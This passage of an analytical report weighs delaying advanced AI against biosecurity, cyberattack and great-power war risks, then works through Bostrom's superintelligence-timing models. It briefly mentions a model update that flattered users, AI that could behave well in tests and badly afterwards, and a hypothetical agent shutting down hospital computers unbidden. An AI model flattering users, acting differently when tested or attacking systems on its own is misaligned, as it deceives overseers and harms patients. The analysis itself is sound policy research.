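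Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. Those networks were small and had nobody defending them, and the models started with access to the network. Real hospitals have at least some defences. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so it can't measure the best models well.

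### Does a slower release help defenders?

The same abilities help defenders. Anthropic used its own models to search its systems and found more than 18,000 security flaws, which it then fixed, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay a new model while it strengthened its defences. Delaying only the public release, as with Mythos Preview, gives defenders a head start, but delaying the model itself keeps it from both defenders and attackers.

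Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a head start helps only if hospitals install the fixes within roughly that time. Many hospitals run old software that they rarely update, and they may miss that deadline.

Biological defence takes longer. Even the Covid-19 vaccines took about nine months, and an epidemic can spread around the world in less time. However, some of the most useful defences don't depend on better AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and orders, and in November 2026 Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a report in Science that the United States had imposed new rules on such orders. Britain has set up a laboratory that will use AI to speed up research on vaccines and medicines, and will also try to stop people using AI to build weapons. The government is putting in £100 million and AI companies up to £200 million, according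 to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

A delay saves lives if it shortens the time between AI gaining a dangerous ability and defences against it arriving. Suppose that from 2027 AI adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic that would kill a million people, and that defences remove this extra risk in 2030. Over those three years, AI would cause about 30,000 expected deaths. If developers hold the models back until 2028 and the defences still arrive in 2030, the delay prevents about 10,000 of them.

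If the defences need the same models, slowing AI development may also delay them until 2031. The dangerous period would then still last three years, and the deaths would only be postponed. If the defences are delayed by more than a year, because funding runs out or laboratories slow their work, the dangerous period gets longer and slowing AI makes things worse. Governments can introduce DNA screening without waiting for new models, but automated searches for software flaws are more likely to depend on them.

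### Epidemics compared with cures

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models closed and hard to trick, and governments required DNA companies to screen orders. The baseline is 0.3%, so AI adds about one percentage point without these measures and 0.1 points with them. The table shows the extra expected deaths from one year at each level of risk, for a rough comparison with the medical gains.

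| Deaths in an average epidemic | AI adds 0.1 points | AI adds one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 million (roughly the scale of Covid-19) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 400 million (about 5% of humanity) | 400,000 | 4 million |

In the illustrative examples of medical progress, a one-year delay led to between 0.7 million and 5.9 million additional deaths within ten years. Suppose the delay also avoids one year of the extra epidemic risk. If that risk is one percentage point, an average epidemic would have to kill 70 million people for the delay to prevent as many deaths as it causes, even using the lower medical figure. If drug trials stay as slow as they are now, a one-year delay to powerful AI leads to only about 80,000 additional deaths within the decade, and an average epidemic would have to kill only eight million people. With the safeguards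 and screening in place, each of these epidemics would have to kill ten times as many.

The average also depends heavily on the worst cases. Suppose that 90% of such epidemics would kill 200,000 people, 9% would kill two million and 1% would kill 400 million. The average is then about 4.4 million deaths, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 1%. Nobody knows whether the true share of these worst cases is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the answer could change the expected deaths by more than any of the disagreements about novices in laboratories.

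The safeguards are easier to judge. If the median expert is right, they would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk no matter how deadly the epidemic was, and screening DNA orders would delay few if any cures.

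## Could an AI race between states lead to war?

A war between powerful countries could kill far more people than most terrorist attacks, and governments might end up fighting over AI even if none of them wants a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen, since both sides lose lives and money by fighting. Two countries that agree on each side's odds of winning could divide whatever they are disputing according to those odds, and both would be better off than if they fought.

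Sometimes states can't reach a deal that both would prefer to war because of a commitment problem, where one side can't credibly promise to keep the deal. Suppose one country is quickly becoming stronger. It might promise not to demand more later, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will be able to demand more. Its rival expects this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Historians call such an attack a preventive war.

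In Fearon's account, the weakening country fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. His example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of more of the Gulf's oil would have given it a lot of bargaining power.

### When no bargain holds

Suppose two countries dispute a territory that is worth 1 unit a year to whoever holds it. The rising country would have a 40% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on, an increase of 0.3. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the territory's value, a combined loss to the two sides of 0.2 units a year.

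If the declining country fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning a territory that will be worth 0.8 a year, for an expected 0.48 a year. If it waits, the rising country will have a 70% chance of winning a war, for an expected 0.56 a year, and will not settle for less. That leaves the declining country with at most 0.44 a year, so it does better by attacking now. The rising country could offer it the whole territory for this year, but a country that cares enough about later years will refuse.

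Powell (2006) gives a general version of this rule. If $\Delta$ is the expected shift in the chance of winning and $c$ is the share of the prize that war destroys, patient countries will fight when

$$\Delta(1-c) > c$$

Here the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.20, so no peaceful bargain holds. If the chance of winning shifted by only 0.2, the left side would be 0.16 and a deal would be possible.

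A slower shift in power is also easier to settle peacefully. When the whole shift takes one year, the declining country attacks if it values each year at more than about 93% of the year before. If the same shift took five years, the rising country could offer the whole territory for five years instead of one, and the declining country would attack only if it valued each year at more than about 98.5% of the year before. This is one reason to think that slower AI development might make war less likely.

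### How AI could shift the balance

The leading country in AI might gain a very large military advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that superintelligence could speed up all military invention. It might produce weapons such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding, and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. A government that believed its rival was a year away from such weapons might expect a shift much larger than 0.3.

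Taiwan makes the problem harder because its factories produce most of the world's most advanced chips. Fearon describes a second kind of commitment problem, in which the disputed territory is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give Stalin tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. If AI becomes a main source of military strength, whoever controls Taiwan's factories will have more bargaining power in every later dispute, so neither China nor the United States can easily give way. An invader probably wouldn't get working factories, because they depend on foreign machines and specialist staff. But a country falling behind might still want to deny the chips to its rival.

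American limits on chip sales also affect whether China expects to fall behind. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The limits help the United States keep its lead, but the more firmly Chinese leaders expect to fall behind, the more reason they have to act before that happens.

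Armies also want AI so they can make decisions faster. Fearon compares two countries that would each gain from striking first to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot. In his model, no peaceful deal is possible when the advantage of striking first exceeds both sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often that large. He thinks it usually worsens other causes of war by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep, as in July 1914, when a few military moves were enough to commit both sides to war. Fast AI systems could similarly leave leaders less time to find out whether an alarm is real.

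Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. But he said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

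### The proposal to deter rivals with sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and each government would hold back because it expected this.

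The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training of its model.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
4. The military bombs the data centres or their power stations.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries are already in this position. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site follows the rules. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail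 because armies want the abilities it would ban and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

If MAIM worked, the threat of force would slow development of the most advanced AI and so delay some medical benefits, although Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare ordinary AI services.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but doubts that it could stop AI progress for good. It also warns that the threats involved could lead to military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

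Secrecy causes another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in cyberattacks that look like ordinary failures, because these cause less diplomatic trouble. But a government cannot easily retaliate when it doesn't know who attacked, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who fired the missiles. A government might also blame a rival for an accident.

Other critics would rather reduce the fear behind such attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however fast AI arrives, for example by making its AI industry harder to disrupt. They propose neither winning the race nor slowing it.

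*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. If they play only once, both end up sabotaging each other. If the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't follow its makers' intentions, the two sides may have reason to cooperate. The result suggests that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describes how rivals might behave, but not that it would keep them safe.

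### Would AGI prompt a preventive attack?

Preventive attacks have been considered before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew too strong. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided against this, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

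Burdette and Demelash conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chance of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also think a country with AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without it would be to stop a rival from getting it. According to RAND, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect that AGI will give a decisive advantage, that it will change the balance of power quickly, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead.

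All three conditions are uncertain, and leaders may not see a shift in power coming. They have received mixed signals about AI for years, and few governments planned for the models of 2026. RAND concluded in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a vague danger.

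Scholars also disagree about how often preventive motives cause wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. In 1914, German leaders were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that Germany's fear of decline probably contributed to the war but did not cause it alone.

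Researchers also disagree about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace compared 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that happened during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries. In 1983 Paul Diehl measured military build-ups differently and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed one led to war. Susan Sample later found that arms races make war more likely, though nuclear weapons make it less likely. Even if arms races and war are linked, the reason may be that countries arm when they already expect to fight.

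Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that AI would lead to a major war. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the two sides want. Under Powell's rule, when war would destroy half or more, even a complete reversal of power ($\Delta = 1$, the maximum) would not make an attack worthwhile.

Thirty years after his original paper, Fearon made a related argument in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. He argues that AGI will not allow a country to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or to block every missile fired in retaliation. Nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its systems off the internet. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups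 make weapons of mass destruction.

But in the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders who wrongly feared an AI-enabled first strike might attack to prevent it. Miles Brundage adds that a country might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

Powell's rule also implies that small attacks are more likely than wars. If sabotaging a data centre made the two sides together lose only 2% of what was at stake, an expected shift of slightly more than two percentage points would be enough to justify it. The rule overstates the temptation because it assumes that an attack settles the contest, whereas sabotage would probably only delay the rival and have to be repeated. Each attempt would also risk retaliation and escalation. An AI race seems much more likely to lead to hacking and sabotage than to an invasion, and the danger of a large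 war comes mostly from those smaller attacks escalating.

### What if only one side slows down?

Some people worry that slowing AI development would make war more likely, because they think America's lead in AI keeps the peace and a one-sided slowdown would give up that lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

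America's lead may be short. If Chinese developers trail American ones by about as much as the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, they are roughly four months behind. A one-year American pause would then leave them about eight months ahead if they kept their present pace. They might slow down, because they learn from American models and have fewer good chips. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, though he has a political interest in saying the limits on chip sales are working.

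On Fearon's theory, a one-sided slowdown by the leading country has two opposite effects. Its rival becomes less afraid of falling behind, so the rival has less reason to attack. Fearon notes that a rising country may even benefit from giving up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own gains. But if the rival keeps going, the country that slowed down becomes the declining one, with its own reason to attack. It could resume AI development instead, which would do it less harm than a war. A short slowdown that the leader can reverse is therefore less dangerous than a long one during which its researchers leave and its data centres go unbuilt.

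A stable lead in AI might deter attacks, but a lead that grows quickly shifts power in a way that could provoke one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this makes talks harder, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But a country that expects to catch up may also have less reason to attack now.

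### The US–China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to start a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing said the dialogue was about the technology's risks and benefits (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*), while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions without a person involved. The two governments did not include this in any written statement after the meeting, VOA reported. China's official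 news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The incident channel could reduce the risk of war by mistake. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital's computers without anyone having told it to attack, Chinese officials with no way to check might think the American government had ordered it. Such a scenario has been plausible since the summer's attack on Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share.

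In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the agreement was easy to reach because neither leader would have considered anything else. Keeping a person involved may not slow military decisions much unless the two countries also set a minimum time for review, because a general can formally approve every strike while following whatever the software recommends.

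Neither agreement solves Fearon's commitment problem, because neither limits how powerful the two countries' AI can become or lets them check each other's progress. The agreements could still prevent a war that starts through a misunderstanding.

### How many deaths, and how much is due to speed?

Estimates of the deaths from a war over AI vary widely. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The center estimated that about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops would die in about three weeks of fighting. Taiwanese losses, civilian deaths and a longer war would raise the total.

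Smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine. *Extinction of the human species* cites these figures but adds that Reisner and colleagues expect less severe effects because they think much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Neither death estimate is for a war between the United States and China.

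The table shows the expected deaths if an AI race adds to the chance of each kind of war.

| War | Deaths | Race adds 0.1 percentage points | Race adds one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan (American and Chinese troops, first weeks) | about 13,000 | 13 | 130 |
| War that kills 10 million | 10 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Nuclear war between India and Pakistan | 2 billion | 2 million | 20 million |
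| Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 5 billion | 5 million | 50 million |

In the illustrative medical examples, a one-year delay in AI led to between 80,000 and 5.9 million additional deaths within ten years. An extra 0.1-percentage-point chance of the largest nuclear war is about as bad, in expected deaths, as the highest of these figures. A conventional war over Taiwan hardly affects the comparison unless it turns nuclear.

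Most of the risk of war would probably exist without an AI race. China claimed Taiwan, and China and the United States had nuclear weapons, long before anyone was racing to build AGI. According to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper on emergency food supplies, two models put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. Because of their date, these estimates don't include today's AI race. If such a war would kill five billion people, a 1% annual risk amounts to 50 million expected deaths a year, not far below the current 62 million deaths a year from all causes.

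Suppose an AI race raised the yearly risk from 1% to 1.1%. The increase would make up one-eleventh of the total risk and would mean five million expected deaths a year. A slowdown could remove only the part of the increase that comes from speed, and the rest would remain as long as both countries wanted to lead in AI. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how large each part is. The low absolute risk in Burdette and Demelash is consistent with a small increase, but with billions of lives at stake, even 0.01 percentage points would mean half a million expected deaths a year.

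Experts also disagree about whether slower development would be safer. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI when governments can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. She thinks a faster and more open race might give them a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and countries racing for a military advantage have good reasons to hide what they know. Slower development would give diplomats more time to build the channels that Trump and Xi have agreed on, but only if both countries slowed down. Models of a mutual pause differ on when each side would keep to it.

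## How much risk of catastrophe would earlier superintelligence justify for people alive today?

In the illustrative medical examples, a one-year delay led to at most 5.9 million more deaths within ten years, and a small added risk of nuclear war could outweigh that. Nick Bostrom's results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are much more favourable to speed, because he counts all the remaining years of people's lives and assumes that superintelligence could make those lives extremely long. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

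### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he says, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect $(1-x) \times 1{,}400$ more years. That is more than 40 years as long as $x$ is below about 97%.

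In general, a launch raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), $m_1$ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If the yearly chance of dying stays at $m$, people live $1/m$ more years on average. The fraction is therefore the value of an average remaining life without superintelligence divided by its value after a successful launch. If a successful launch would make the rest of people's lives twice as valuable, the break-even risk is 50%. If it would make them only a tenth more valuable, the break-even risk is 9%.

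| Remaining life after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because it never stops ageing, and the break-even risk is 33% if life is no better than now. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. If superintelligence added ten years to everyone's remaining life, the break-even risk would be 20%.

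### When to launch

Most people who want to slow AI would like to build it later and more safely, which a choice between now and never leaves out. Bostrom therefore lets the risk $p$ fall over time as safety research advances. If it starts at $p_0$ and falls at a constant proportional rate $\lambda$, then after $t$ years it is $p(t) = p_0 e^{-\lambda t}$. A person alive today can expect this many more years if the launch happens at time $t$:

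$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\frac{1-p(t)}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time the person can expect to live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

Suppose that the risk is 50% and another year of research would cut it by a tenth, or five percentage points. That reduction is worth 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years for the average person. But 2.5% of people die during the year, and each of them loses an expected 700 years, which comes to about 18 years for the average person, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 10%, another year of research gains the average person only 14 years and the deaths lose about 32, so it is better to launch.

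The best time is when the gain and the loss are equal. Setting the derivative of $E(t)$ to zero and dividing out the common factors gives

$$m_1 - m_0(1-p) + \lambda p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda}$$

So people should wait until the risk has fallen to $p^*$ and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, $\lambda$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% gets there after 9.4 years. In his Appendix A, Bostrom solves for the waiting time directly:

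$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+\lambda)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

This is the same result, since it is the time at which $p_0 e^{-\lambda t}$ equals $p^*$. The table gives the thresholds and some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
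| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

One entry in Bostrom's table seems wrong. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

If safety research makes no progress, waiting is pointless and the threshold is 97%, as in the first model. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and the longest waits are justified when its speed is somewhere in between. Nobody has measured this rate of progress, $\lambda$, for AI, so people who agree that the risk is 50% today could reasonably disagree about whether to wait nine years or not at all.

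The best wait before launch is 9.4 years, which raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. About a fifth of people die in the meantime, and the launch then has a 19% chance of killing everyone else. Waiting 30 years would cut that chance to about 2%, but in this model more than half of the people alive today would be dead by then, and average expected remaining life would fall to about 670 years.

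### Discounting and diminishing value

The 1,400-year figure matters much less if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. An average of 1,400 more years is then worth about 33 years of life today, and 40 more years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

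He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which has the opposite effect. Last, he allows for extra years being worth less to people who already expect a long life. Few people would accept a coin flip between immediate death and twice as many remaining years, and a model that values every year equally can't explain why. Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health research. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes them 1.67 times as valuable, so a person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip. They would still accept a 39% chance of immediate death and a 61% chance of doubling their remaining years, a gamble many people would probably refuse.

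The table shows how long to wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First timing model | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
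| Extra years worth less and less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

None of these changes moves the answer by more than a few years when the risk starts at 50% or 80%. With all three changes, people who start at either level should launch once the risk falls to about 21%. Beyond a certain point, making life after the launch better changes little. With the 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if success would be infinitely good, because waiting lets more of them live to see it.

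### Safety research once AGI exists

In those models the risk falls at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks that researchers will learn much more once they can study a real AGI, and that they will find the easiest improvements first. He therefore divides the time after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely into stages, with rates chosen for illustration. The risk falls 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by nearly half.

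The table shows the best pause length, counted from the day AGI exists, when the rate in the third stage is 10%. In the last column, the risk also falls by 10% per year before AGI arrives.

| Risk today | AGI exists now | AGI arrives in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.5 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

Several of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. The results are therefore better evidence for having some pause than for any particular length. Only the 1.3-year pauses match the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for, and he wanted it before models reach critical levels of capability, whereas Bostrom wants the pause afterwards.

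If people could choose how fast to reach AGI, Bostrom finds that they should often hurry to build it and then pause before launching it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% and safety research before AGI cuts that risk by only 5% a year. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If the risk is 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI would otherwise have arrived.

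The advice to hurry depends on developers pausing after they build AGI and before they launch it. A developer that built AGI immediately and skipped the pause would launch at the full 20% risk, whereas five years of slower progress would have reduced the risk to about 15% before any pause began. Bostrom says that today's leading developer is only a few months ahead. A company with such a short lead could hardly pause for 1.3 years unless its rivals did too.

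### Testing before launch

Bostrom models uncertainty about how dangerous a particular system is by giving its starting risk seven equally likely values, from 1% to 99%. In the model, developers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

Such a test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but it can reveal very dangerous systems. The seven values average 50%. If developers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

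Developers who use these results no longer need a fixed launch date. If AGI arrives in five years, Bostrom finds that testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI exists now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing can launch early, and the average risk rises slightly from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing leaves people better off on average in both cases.

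Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. For example, expert testers said that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and the updated model flattered users. Bostrom's model leaves out this kind of failure and the possibility that an AI could behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

### Two other models of the choice

In an earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, superintelligence protects humanity from other threats to its survival, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to those threats for longer. People should wait for as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, faster than the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. If $\delta$ is that yearly risk and the danger of launching falls at rate $\lambda$, the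 threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \lambda}$$

This is Bostrom's formula with $m_1$ set to zero and humanity's chance of extinction in place of a person's chance of dying. Suppose, for illustration, that $\delta$ is 0.1% a year and the danger of launching falls by 10% a year. People should then wait until the danger is about 1%, which takes about 38 years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom's threshold is 20 times as high because people die of ordinary causes far more often than species go extinct. Whether ordinary deaths should determine how long to wait depends on how much future people count.

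Charles Jones studied a different choice, in which a society decides how long to run an AI that makes it richer but has a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. According to Bostrom, the best length of time is very sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value. A simple version of the problem shows why. Another year of AI raises everyone's income by a fraction $g$ but kills them all with probability $\delta$. They should continue until a year of life is worth $g/\delta$ times a year's income.

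If incomes grow by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk is ten, and people should stop AI development once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly income. Suppose that people today value it at six times their yearly income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they reach ten times once they are about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is 33%. If extra income loses its value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), they should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

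Bostrom reports that Jones also found people would tolerate far more risk if AI reduced death rates as well, which fits Bostrom's own results. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth, but more reason to risk them for a much longer life. Bostrom also mentions a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner arguing that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the risk at first, because richer societies spend more on safety.

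### Bostrom's death rate is too high

Bostrom's timing formula uses a death rate of 2.5% a year for people alive today, which he gets by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. With 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he quotes in his introduction. The average of 40 years is reasonable, but most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die several decades from now. Using a constant death rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

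The rule for when to launch still holds if the death rate changes over time, as long as $m_0$ is the rate at the moment of decision. With the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the rule implies that people should launch when the risk reaches about 6%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's version. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it reaches 1.1%, the threshold rises to about 9%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes about 16 years to fall that far, compared with nine years to reach Bostrom's threshold.

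The correction matters most for people who think the risk is moderate. If the risk of launching were 10% today, launching immediately would be best under Bostrom's figures, but waiting between four and five years would be best under the actual death rate. At a risk of 5%, an immediate launch is still best for life expectancy. The correction does not affect the 97% figure, which depends only on the average number of years people have left.

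### How much life would superintelligence add?

Nobody has shown that any technology could keep people's death rates at those of a 20-year-old. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as a conservative estimate, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The exact figure hardly matters if people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth 32.6 years of life today, and living forever would be worth 33.3. Whether superintelligence adds centuries or only a decade or two matters far more.

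The table uses Bostrom's original death rate and assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Launch once risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15% | 11 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 20 years |
| 50 years | 20% | 4% | 24 years |

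Slow clinical trials have little effect on the best launch date. A ten-year wait for new treatments after the launch would lower the threshold in the first row only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because the wait would be the same whatever the launch date.

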